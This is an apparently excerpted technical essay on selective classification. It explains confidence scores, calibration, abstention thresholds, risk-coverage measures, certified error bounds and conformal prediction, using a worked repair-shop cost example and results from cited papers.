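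Suppose four parts have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. At a boldness of 1, the cut-off is 0.25, so the inquirer rejects the last two parts and suspends judgment between the first two. At 0.6, the cut-off is 0.15, so the inquirer rejects only the last part and suspends judgment among the other three. At 0, the inquirer rejects nothing. Suspension therefore comes in degrees, and the inquirer compares it with definite answers on a single scale. If a definite answer and suspension are equally good, Levi's rule favours suspension.

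The rule can also recommend believing something improbable. With ten candidates, one at 19% and the others at 9% each, an inquirer with a boldness of 1 rejects the nine and fully believes the one at 19%. Neither of our shops should buy a part on that basis. Boldness also doesn't depend on the price of parts, so both shops could reach the same belief and still need different thresholds for acting. Levi's rule is therefore more useful for deciding what a diagnostic report should contain than for deciding when a robot should move.

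It also gives people who disagree a way to continue. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, explains that for Levi, two inquirers who disagree can always retreat to what their views have in common. If one technician blames the bearing and another blames the shaft, both can adopt the weaker belief that it is one of the two, and look for a measurement they can use to find out which.

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgment is an attitude towards a question and involves more than lacking a belief. Someone who has never heard of a machine has no belief about what is wrong with it, but has not suspended judgment. She links suspension to inquiry, so a person who suspends judgment still treats the question as open. Other philosophers defend simpler accounts that do not require the person to treat the question this way.

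The distinction is useful in software whichever account is right. An empty diagnosis field could mean that the system abstained, that it crashed, or that nobody ran it. A technician who finds it empty cannot tell whether to rerun the system or look for new evidence. Abstention should therefore have its own entry in the record.

### What each design needs

Jeffrey notes that people can adjust the size of a bet to match their confidence that the ice on a lake will hold, but a skater cannot arrange to fall in only part way. Similarly, a robot that replaces parts can only carry out a command or do nothing, and a prediction such as "bearing, 0.40" is not a command. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. A robot's controls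 are an extreme case because they cannot take a probability as input at all, so somebody has to supply a rule that turns the number into a command.

Reporting probabilities works best when one predictor serves many users who make their own decisions. The probabilities must be accurate around each user's threshold, and raw confidence scores often aren't. Users also need a probability for every plausible part, because the most likely part may not be the best one to try, as with the motor and the belt. They must also know their own costs and apply the threshold every time. Otherwise, the shop may act on weak predictions, as it would under forced answering.

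Building abstention into the predictor makes more sense when it has a single use with stable costs, such as guiding a robot at one bench. Its score then only has to rank the cases well, because the builder can test several thresholds on past repairs and keep the one that earned the most. But somebody must be responsible for changing the threshold when prices change.

Jeffrey's other suggestion, a separate decision for each use, allows one predictor to control machines in both shops. The predictor estimates the probabilities, each shop enters its own costs, and software between the predictor and the robot weighs the probabilities against the costs and either issues a command or abstains. The builder can improve the predictor and the shops can change their prices independently, so a new price doesn't require retraining. This only works if the shops keep their figures up to date. If a shop leaves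 the price of a part blank, the software needs a default, and whoever chooses it will have to make the judgment Rudner described without knowing that shop's costs.

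## Where the confidence score comes from and how it misleads

The cost rules above use a known probability *p*, but a real system has to compute a confidence score from one predictor's output, the outputs of several predictors, stored examples or a record of past mistakes. These sources need different amounts of resources and fail on different cases.

### Scores from the predictor itself

The confidence score that takes the least extra computation is the largest softmax output, because every softmax classifier already produces it. Its main weakness, as Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, is that it can be high for wrong answers as well as right ones. This is partly because scaling up the raw scores raises confidence even when the evidence is no better. For example, doubling raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0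 raises the largest softmax output from 0.67 to 0.87. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* identifies this sensitivity to scale in several popular confidence scores and proposes two replacements based on the raw scores.

Language models write their answers, so they need a different kind of confidence score. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several. The simplest averages the log-probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. Another prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False", which takes one more short run.

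Disagreement is a second source. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Each receives the same input, and the score is either the average of their top outputs or a measure of how much they differ. Five networks cost about five times as much to train and run as one. For language models, the equivalent is to ask the same question repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues draw ten extra answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the "semantic entropy":

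entropy = −(sum over groups of share × ln share)

Ten answers with one meaning have an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Low entropy counts as high confidence, but answers can agree and still be wrong. If the shop's old records listed a bad bearing whenever the shaft was bent, five networks trained on them would all predict a bad bearing.

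### Scores from stored cases and past mistakes

A third kind of score measures how close a new case is to known examples. It needs no training, but the system has to store a reference collection and search it for every case. Sarkar and colleagues based their caption checker on the similarity between an image and its caption, but found that the same similarity could mean a good match for one kind of image and a poor one for another. To correct for this, the checker averages the nearest stored examples to get a steadier reference point and compares the proposed caption with similar but wrong ones. They avoided using a large model to check captions, partly because it can need more computation than the model it checks.

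A distance score may still not reflect ambiguity, since a machine can closely resemble a hundred past repair cases where half needed a bearing and the other half needed a shaft.

The fourth source is a separate judge, trained on examples of the predictor's right and wrong answers. Pugnana and colleagues describe one called ConfidNet. When a classifier makes a mistake, the probability it gave to the true answer is usually low. The true answer isn't known at the time of use, so a second network is trained to estimate that probability from the input. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler "probe", a logistic regression that takes the language model's internal numbers at the end of an answer and returns a probability that the answer is right. The probe needs little extra computation to run, but somebody must first mark a few thousand answers right or wrong. The scores attached to predicted protein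 structures, and some of those for robot controllers, also come from trained judges. A judge learns the mistakes of one predictor, so a new predictor needs a new judge. A predictor that rarely errs provides few mistakes to train on, though the shop's 670 wasted parts would be useful examples.

### Good order, wrong numbers

A common measure of ranking quality is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Three ways of scoring the repair shop's machines show how it differs from calibration:

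| Scores for the three groups | Ranking (AUROC) | Calibration | Net gain at a threshold of 0.30 | Net gain at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.81 | Good | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| 0.99, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.81 | Bad | $30,000 | $130,000 |
| 0.33 for every machine | 0.50 | Good | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Raising the threshold to 0.80 recovers the whole loss from the inflated scores, but no threshold helps with the uniform ones.

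One badly calibrated group is enough to lose money. Suppose the predictions scored 0.40 are right only 20% of the time. The shop still acts on them, since 0.40 is above 0.30, but each attempt now loses $100 on average. The 300 machines in this group lose $30,000 instead of earning $30,000, and the shop nets $70,000 instead of $130,000. It would have netted $100,000 by repairing only the 200 easiest machines.

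The order of the groups is still correct, so the shop can fix this by comparing scores with results. After 50 attempts scored 0.40, it would have about 10 successful repairs instead of the expected 20, too few to explain by bad luck. It could then relabel 0.40 as 0.20. Temperature scaling, a common automatic correction, divides every raw score by one number, chosen so that confidence matches how often predictions were correct in past cases. For example, dividing raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 by two lowers the top softmax output from 0.67 to 0.51.

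### The distance from a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why real systems fall short of a perfect order, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. They call the shortfall in precision at a given coverage the "selective classification gap", and give an upper bound on it with five terms:

| Cause | Example in the repair shop | What reduces it |
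|---|---|---|
| Noise in the cases | Two faults produce the same vibration | Cleaner records; otherwise a new measurement |
| A predictor that is too simple | A straight boundary where the true one curves | A larger or better model |
| Ranking error | Hard machines score above easy ones | An ensemble or a trained judge |
| Small samples | The threshold rests on a few dozen repairs | More past repairs |
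| Imperfect training and distribution shift | Machines arrive from a new manufacturer | Better training, and data from the new machines |

In the shop, a perfect order would put the 330 correctly diagnosed machines first and earn $231,000. With the real scores, the best 330 machines are the 200 easiest and 130 from the middle group, and about 212 of those repairs succeed. Precision is therefore 64%, which is 36 percentage points below the perfect order. None of that gap is ranking error if nothing in the data could split the groups further. If every machine scored 0.33, the shop would be choosing at random and precision would fall to 33%. That further loss of 31 points would all be ranking error.

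Rescaling can't remove those 31 points. A shop that acts on 330 machines picks the ones with the highest scores, and any correction that preserves the order of the scores selects the same machines. Temperature scaling can change the order of two cases when there are three or more possible answers. In one example from Rabanser and Papernot, the first case scores 0.58 and the second 0.51 before scaling, but afterward they score 0.41 and 0.43. They consider such swaps too rare to matter much. A cruder method gives every case within a wide interval the same score, which makes the order worse by creating ties.

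Their experiments mostly agree with this. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks narrowed it most. The gap also depended heavily on how difficult the cases were. When Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the gap averaged over all levels of coverage was 10.7 points on the full set, 1.8 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the noisiest. A model three times the size had a gap of 8.2 points on the full set.

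Rabanser and Papernot also describe a practical test for ranking error. They use a small network to predict the system's mistakes from its internal features. If the network predicts mistakes better than the system's own confidence score does, the ranking can still improve. On CIFAR-100, the test showed a lot of room for improvement in plain softmax scores, with or without temperature scaling, and little in ensembles.

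Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, look for the best confidence score that can be computed from a classifier's existing outputs, without retraining or changing the classifier. A shop whose scores rank predictions poorly can therefore try other formulas before training five networks.

### SelectiveNet and what its gain came from

The fifth approach trains the predictor and its reject option together. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) explains the idea with two students whose exam covers ten topics but lets them choose five questions. One studies only the five easiest topics, and the other has to study all ten. An ordinary classifier is like the second student because it spends effort on cases it will later reject.

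SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs. The first predicts the answer, the second gives a selection score between 0 and 1, and the third makes its own prediction during training only. For a target coverage *c*, training minimises

½ × [loss on selected cases + 32 × (shortfall below *c*)²] + ½ × [loss on all cases]

The squared term stops the network from selecting almost nothing. The last term, which comes from the third output, makes the network learn from every training case. Without it, the network would settle on a subset before learning useful features.

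On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% when it answered 80% of the images. Using an ordinary network's largest softmax output as the confidence score gave 1.05%, and running one network 100 times with random parts switched off gave 1.08%. The improvement was consistent across coverage levels, but Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate network for each level.

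Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) later concluded in *Towards Better Selective Classification* that the gain came from the special training, which had produced a classifier that did better on new cases, and not from the selection mechanism. They kept the trained networks but ranked the cases by the largest softmax output instead of the selection score, and the results improved.

Broader evidence is consistent with that. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods, including SelectiveNet and several that add "abstain" to the list of answers, on 44 datasets. They found no clear winner, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Researchers still work on joint training, for example in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026), but a builder who wants fewer wrong actions can reasonably start with a better predictor and a simple confidence score.

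### Language models trained to abstain

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the same pattern in language models. Developers can make a model abstain by checking its answers from outside, with a score and a threshold, or by training it to say "I don't know". Models trained to abstain often look better, but they also answer different numbers of questions, and a model can lower its error rate by answering less. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the two approaches at the same coverage, using this identity:

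error rate = (wrong answers at the start − net corrections − wrong answers withheld) ÷ questions answered

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and has to withhold 30 answers. If 24 of the withheld answers are wrong, 16 errors remain among the other 70, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects five of the remaining errors, the error rate falls to 16%, although the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

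They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The strongest rival was TruthRL, a training method that rewards a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. They then checked how many of the withheld questions the original model would have got wrong:

| Method | Withheld questions the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Original model, log-probability score | 59% |
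| Original model, semantic entropy | 85% |
| TruthRL | 84% |

So TruthRL was no better at selecting which answers to withhold than an outside score that needed no training. Its remaining advantage was a net correction of about five answers for every 100 it gave.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only to answer correctly and added the probe afterwards. At matched coverage, the error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. Its error rate was about 5 points lower with the new method, while the other two models' was 0.3 points higher. This is good evidence that training a model to abstain adds little beyond better answers, but weaker evidence that omitting that training reduces errors. The questions were also short and factual, and Zhang and colleagues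 leave larger models and agents for later work.

The outside score has a clearer advantage when costs change. A shop whose parts double in price can change its threshold the same day. With TruthRL, the shop would have to adjust the reward for abstaining, which controls coverage poorly. When that reward was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the models answered almost everything. Raising it to −0.9 cut coverage sharply, and raising it further had little effect.

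Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. A shop that updates its predictor should recheck the confidence score, even if the new predictor is more accurate.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

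The most dangerous errors come with high scores. A simple classifier can give an unfamiliar machine a score close to 1 when the machine's readings fall far from the boundary between two faults, because the difference between the raw scores grows with that distance. A difference of 1 gives a softmax output of 0.73, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995. A loose sensor can cause this by sending a reading ten times stronger than any in training.

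Suppose 100 machines arrive from a new manufacturer, and the system misdiagnoses every one with a confidence of 0.95. The shop wastes $30,000. If the manager then raises the threshold to 0.90, the system will act only on those 100 machines and set aside all the ones it can diagnose correctly. Recalibrating on past repairs won't help either, since none of those repairs involved the new machines.

Rabanser and Papernot measured a milder form of this. They added noise, blur, fog and other damage to photographs at increasing severity, and separately tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital outside its training data. The more the images differed from the training data, the wider the gap became, and abstaining no longer isolated the easy cases.

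A distance score with its own limit can serve as a separate check for novelty. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that researchers generally test novelty detectors only on how well they spot unfamiliar inputs, when the purpose is to protect the quality of the predictions. A detector that flags every machine with a new paint colour may spot novelty very well, but it would set aside machines that the predictor could have diagnosed correctly. The shop should judge the detector and the confidence score together, by the parts and repairs they save.

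## The trade-off between coverage and precision, and how to set the threshold

Every threshold gives a system one level of coverage and one level of precision, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces a curve. Researchers usually plot the error rate among answered cases instead of precision and call the result the risk-coverage curve. If the repair shop's scores identify its three groups of machines correctly, the curve passes through these points:

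| Machines acted on | Coverage | Precision | Wasted parts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 200 | 20% | 80% | 40 | $100,000 |
| Best 500 | 50% | 56% | 220 | $130,000 |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 33% | 670 | $30,000 |

The most profitable setting is less precise than the strictest one, because it includes the middle 300 machines, which lower average precision but are still worth trying. When the shop lowers the threshold, it should look at the success rate of the machines it is adding, because the average over all replacements can hide losses. At full coverage the average is 33%, above the break-even rate of 30%, but the last 500 replacements lose money. A manager who kept lowering the threshold while average precision stayed above break-even would end up at forced answering.

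### When a higher threshold does not raise precision

Raising the threshold removes the answered cases with the lowest scores. Precision rises only if those cases are wrong more often than the ones that remain. This condition fails at high thresholds when the 100 misdiagnosed machines from a new manufacturer, all scored 0.95, are included. Precision is then 47% at a threshold of 0.40 and 53% at 0.80, but it falls to zero at 0.90, where only those machines remain.

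*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this happens. A case's margin is its confidence score if the answer is right and minus that score if it is wrong, so a threshold of 1 keeps the cases with margins of at least 1 or at most −1. If the margins follow a bell curve, raising the threshold improves accuracy on the answered cases when the system is right on more than half of all cases, and lowers it when the system is right on less than half. For example, if the curve has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the system is right on 31% of all cases but on only 18% of those it still answers at a threshold of 1. The repair shop also starts below half, at 33%, but its margins don't form a single bell curve, so a higher threshold still helps.

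### What a single number hides

Researchers who want to compare confidence scores without choosing a threshold often use the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. They sort the cases by score, calculate the error rate for the top case, the top two, the top three and so on, and average the results:

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) ÷ *n*

*R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* highest-scoring cases, and a lower area is better. The repair shop's AURC is 0.44. As *When should we trust the annotation?* points out, a random order would have the same error rate at every level of coverage, so its AURC here would be 0.67. A perfect order would give 0.30 rather than zero, because the system eventually has to include its wrong answers.

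The AURC does not depend on costs. Suppose a cruder score gave the best 200 machines and the next 300 the same value, 0.56. The AURC would worsen from 0.44 to 0.51, but the shop would still act on the same 500 machines and earn the same $130,000.

A few confident mistakes can also dominate the area, because an error at the top of the order counts in every later error rate. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites the area as a weighted sum of errors, with weights of −ln(share of cases that score higher). Among 1,000 cases, an error in first place counts almost eleven times as much as one in 500th place. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues found that on one set of photographs the AURC gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking. The other method had made a few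 very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all cases, not just the answered ones. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in 500th place. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching measures changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. The AUGRC is a fairer summary of ranking and accuracy, but it still averages over thresholds that a given shop would never use.

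Coverage at a fixed error rate is closer to what a user needs to know. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) tested models that answered questions about pictures. The best were over 71% accurate, but when they used softmax scores to decide when to abstain and could get only 1% of their answers wrong, they answered fewer than 8% of the questions. In one case, using a model trained to judge the answers raised coverage from 5.0% to 16.7%. For users who know their costs, Whitehead and colleagues propose a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*c* for a wrong answer. In the repair shop, *c* would be $300 ÷ $700, or 0.43.

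### Groups behind a good average

Suppose that 20 of the shop's 200 easiest machines are of one brand, and that the system diagnoses only 4 of those correctly. Precision is then 87% on the other 180 and still 80% across all 200. The shop would earn $2,000 more by leaving the 20 machines alone, but the curve would not show this.

Jones and colleagues studied five datasets in which networks tend to learn shortcuts. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed. The network can be confident that such a patient is healthy, so its confidence score does not protect against this error.

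Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped less in the groups where the networks were least accurate. On a dataset of sentence pairs, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell. Jones and colleagues also trained networks to reach similar accuracy in every group before abstaining, and abstaining then raised accuracy in all the groups. That training requires group labels, which are not always available. A repair shop usually knows the brand of each machine, so it can at least check precision separately for each brand.

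A group can also have a low error rate because the system abstains on most of that group's cases. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, examined three image models that classified birds shown against land or water. With a threshold meant to give 80% coverage, the models answered cases from the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. The confidence score was the gap between the two highest raw scores, and an unusual background could shrink that gap. Using the highest raw score instead reduced the difference in coverage to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

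On a second dataset, of everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 percentage points. Sahoo and colleagues therefore don't recommend any single score. They suggest comparing any improvement with the effect of adding random noise. Noise also evens out coverage, but only by making the choice of cases more arbitrary.

Deliberate correction can reduce differences between groups. In an income-prediction task in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), abstaining on uncertain cases left the rate of missed high earners up to 40 percentage points apart between demographic groups. A method that also withheld predictions likely to be unfair reduced this gap to 20 points. But abstention doesn't always produce large differences. The models in *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which predict how students will answer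 questions, abstained on about 20% of cases. Their abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones.

### Certifying a threshold on past cases

Precision on past cases can be a matter of luck, especially when there are few of them. Suppose a factory wants fewer than 5% of a robot's actions to be wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 independent actions without an error would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. After 59 actions with no errors, the factory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. For an error rate below 1%, it needs 299. In general, *n* actions without an error give an upper bound of

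1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If one of the actions fails, the factory needs 93 instead of 59 to support the 5% claim.

The 95% describes how often the procedure works, which is different from the chance that a certified system is good. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the extreme example of a system that is wrong 40% of the time and may act only if it passes a test of 20 cases. Twenty right answers would give an upper bound of 14% on its error rate, below the target of 20%. The system would get all 20 right only about once in 27,000 attempts, but it acts only after such a pass, and 40% of those actions are wrong.

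The repair shop only needs a success rate above 30%. Suppose it has tried 50 machines with scores of 0.40 and repaired 20. This matches the expected 40%, but if the true rate were only 30%, the shop would still see 20 or more successes about 8% of the time. For 40 or more successes in 100 attempts, that chance falls to 2%. A shop that wanted 95% confidence would therefore need more than 50 attempts to justify acting on this group.

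These calculations assume somebody chose the threshold before looking at the results. In practice, people often try many thresholds on the same cases and keep the one with the highest coverage that seems to meet the target. This favours thresholds whose error rates on those cases were low by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated the practice with 200 held-out cases and a 5% target. On new cases, the error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials.

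Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced a procedure in 2017 that corrects for the search:

1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence score and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases that clear the threshold, and use the binomial distribution to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
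4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time until the search ends.

With 5,000 cases, the halving search takes 13 steps. Each step's bound has some chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong can be as large as the sum of those chances. The procedure therefore divides the total allowance by the number of steps, so an allowance of 5% leaves about 0.4% for each. This raises the number of error-free actions needed for a 5% target from 59 to 109. Testing 200 thresholds one by one would raise it to 162, which is why the halving search is useful. The user should also check the final bound, because it can miss the target if the scores rank the cases badly.

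Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and allowed only a 0.1% chance of failure. With a target error rate of 2%, the system answered 85% of new images and got 1.5% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong.

A system calibrated on a smaller sample has to abstain more often. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used 1,000 held-out images from the same collection and corrected for testing 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With a target error rate of 5%, the system using the best score answered 85% of new images, with an observed error rate of 2.05%. It could have answered more and still met the target, but the sample was too small to confirm this. With 250 held-out images, the method could not certify any threshold at the 5% target for scores based on distance from known examples.

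The formula for the bound also affects how much data is needed. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 held-out cases, a 10% target and 90% confidence, the exact binomial bound requires 73 cases without an error. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser formula, requires 380, more than the 200 available, so it could not certify even a perfect system. Another way to save data is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and certify it on a second. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) shows that the second set then needs no correction for the search, because only one threshold is tested on it.

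### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee for a set of answers instead of a single one. Suppose the repair shop has records of 99 past repairs and wants its sets to contain the right part 90% of the time:

1. For each past repair, take the probability the system gave to the part that proved to be right, and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the right part was a surprise.
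2. Sort the 99 results and find the 90th smallest. (The position is 90% of 99 + 1, rounded up if necessary.) Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new machine, put every part with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15, into the prediction set.
4. Act if the set contains exactly one part, and otherwise set the machine aside.

If a machine's candidate parts have probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, its set contains one part and the shop acts. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the set contains three parts and the shop abstains. Rabanser describes a more general rule, in which the user chooses a maximum set size and the system defers when a set is larger or empty. KnowNo, a planning system for robots, asks a person for help when its set contains more than one option.

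The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of arrival was equally likely for the 99 old machines and the new one, but it doesn't require accurate probabilities. The new machine's result is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor predictor still meets the target, but its sets are large, so the shop rarely acts.

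### Why the guarantee does not cover the cases acted on

The 90% is an average over all machines, including those the shop sets aside. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, explain the problem using a case with two possible answers. A set that contains both answers cannot be wrong, so all the errors fall on the smaller sets, which are the ones the shop acts on. Suppose 1,000 machines each have one of two faults and 100 of the sets miss the right one, as the 90% guarantee allows. If 500 sets contain a single answer and the rest contain both, 20% of the shop's replacements are wrong. If only 200 sets contain a single answer, half of the replacements are wrong.

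Some guarantees for abstaining systems have the same limitation because they cover the chance that a system acts and is wrong. When the shop acts on only the 200 easiest of its 1,000 machines, 40 receive a wrong part, which is 4% of all machines but 20% of the replacements. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) defines risk as the first percentage. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for a system that samples a language model repeatedly and refuses when no answer clearly leads. They warn that the bound does not limit the error rate among answered questions, which is close to the bounded figure only when the system answers nearly everything. A buyer who reads "at most 5% errors" should ask whether the 5% is a share of all cases or of the actions.

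Conformal risk control extends the method from missed answers to other kinds of loss. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restates the standard rule, which chooses the least strict setting that satisfies

(total loss on the past cases + 1) ÷ (number of past cases + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new case. With 99 past cases and a 10% target, the rule allows a total loss of up to 9 on the past cases. The rule works only if a higher threshold never increases the loss. The error rate among answered cases doesn't always meet this condition, because a higher threshold may remove a right answer and leave the wrong ones.

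Angelopoulos proves that a guarantee is still possible with a safety allowance. The size of the allowance depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is removed from the sample, and it is small when the scores rank cases well. The allowance was 0.6 percentage points in a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 1,000 past cases and a target of 90% accuracy. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the allowance and slightly above with it.

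This guarantee holds on average over the samples of past cases a user might have drawn, so a user with an unlucky sample can end up above the target error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure limits the chance of that. In the ImageNet test, a method with this stronger kind of guarantee answered fewer cases. A shop that sets its threshold once and keeps it for a year has good reason to accept the lower coverage, because it relies on a single sample.

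### Calibrating on the cases that lead to action

Selective conformal methods try to make the guarantee apply to the cases the system selects. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) first choose which cases to accept, then calibrate the prediction sets using only the past cases that would have passed the same test. They recalculate the acceptance threshold with the new case included, because a threshold based on past cases alone would make the new case no longer exchangeable with them. The method needs at least 9 accepted past cases for a 10% target and 99 for a 1% target, so a system that rarely acts will take a long time to collect enough.

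Cases that arrive one at a time are harder to handle, because earlier results may affect which later cases the system selects. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that one published method for this setting does not provide its intended guarantee. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to calibrate on a "reference set" of past cases that remain exchangeable with the new one after selection.

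The selection can also depend on the prediction set itself, as when the shop acts only on sets with one part. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) addresses this for users who want only sets small enough to be useful. OnlineSCI, a method by Humbert and colleagues, adjusts its threshold only after the cases it selects. In their simulation with two possible answers and a 10% target, its error rate among selected cases stayed close to 10%, while a standard online method's was far higher.

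If the shop wants only one answer per machine, it can skip the sets. *LEC* (2025) describes a way to directly choose the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the error rate among them below a target. This limit again holds on average over possible samples. Conformal selection, a related method for choosing laboratory experiments, limits the expected share of failures in a whole batch.

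### When the new cases are different

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Zhou and Wang simulated what happens when they don't, by certifying thresholds on three groups of cases and using them on three others. The exact binomial method was supposed to exceed a 10% error rate in at most 10% of trials, but it did so in 27%. When they mixed all six groups before dividing the cases, it exceeded that rate in none of the trials.

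They also tested a system that detects faults from sound, using recordings of seven types of machine. Valves were the hardest to diagnose. With certified thresholds, the error rate exceeded a 40% target in 63% of the trials in which valves were among the new machines, and in none of the others. The certificate covered the average error over the old machine types, which did not include valves in those trials.

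A cautious user can calculate a threshold for each known group and apply the strictest one to every machine. In the simulation, this cut the failures from 27% to 1% of trials, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Most shops would do better to set aside every machine of an unfamiliar type until they have enough results to calibrate on that type.

### When the shop sees only some outcomes

A repair shop learns whether the system's guess was right only if the shop fits the suggested part. If it acts on scores of 0.30 and above, it can use its records to work out how a threshold of 0.50 would have performed, because they include the outcome for every machine above 0.50. It cannot do this for a threshold of 0.20, because it has no outcomes for machines scored between 0.20 and 0.30. The shop can therefore discover that it is acting too often, but not that it is abstaining too often. If an update made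 the system right on half of the machines it scores at 0.10, the shop would go on setting them aside and would not learn of the improvement.

This is the problem of selective labels, which also arises when a bank sees repayments only from people it lent money to. It also makes groups hard to compare. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can make accepted members of two groups look equally qualified while the groups as a whole remain unequal. A second model can predict the missing outcomes, but its errors then distort the comparison.

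*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) introduces ExAUL, a method for systems that receive only a thumbs up or down on the answers they give. ExAUL keeps a weight for each of many possible thresholds. For each case, it picks a threshold at random, favoring those with higher weights, and then lowers the weights of thresholds that would have led to errors or needless abstentions.

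Its main advance is learning about many thresholds from one outcome. If a case scores 0.80 and the system answers, every threshold up to 0.80 would have produced the same answer, so the user's response applies to all of them. If the system abstains on a case that scores 0.20, every threshold above 0.20 would also have abstained. Lee and colleagues prove that with this method the error rate approaches its target about as fast as it would if the system saw every right answer. The proof holds even if new cases don't resemble old ones, or if a user picks questions to cause errors.

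They tested ExAUL mostly on factual questions, with a language model in place of the human users. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a target error rate of 10%, the error rate among answers fell to about 11%, compared with 19% for a system that answered everything. When four fifths of the questions came from the harder of two datasets, the error rate was 11–14%. In these mixed streams, it was 16–21% on the harder questions and 5–7% on the easier ones, so the average again hid a difference between groups.

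The guarantee is also weak when there are few cases. With 1,000 possible thresholds and 95% confidence, it allows the number of wrong answers to exceed the target by about 7% of all cases after 30,000 cases, and by about 40% after 1,000. A shop with 1,000 machines would get almost no protection from it, and each exploratory action would use up a $300 part.

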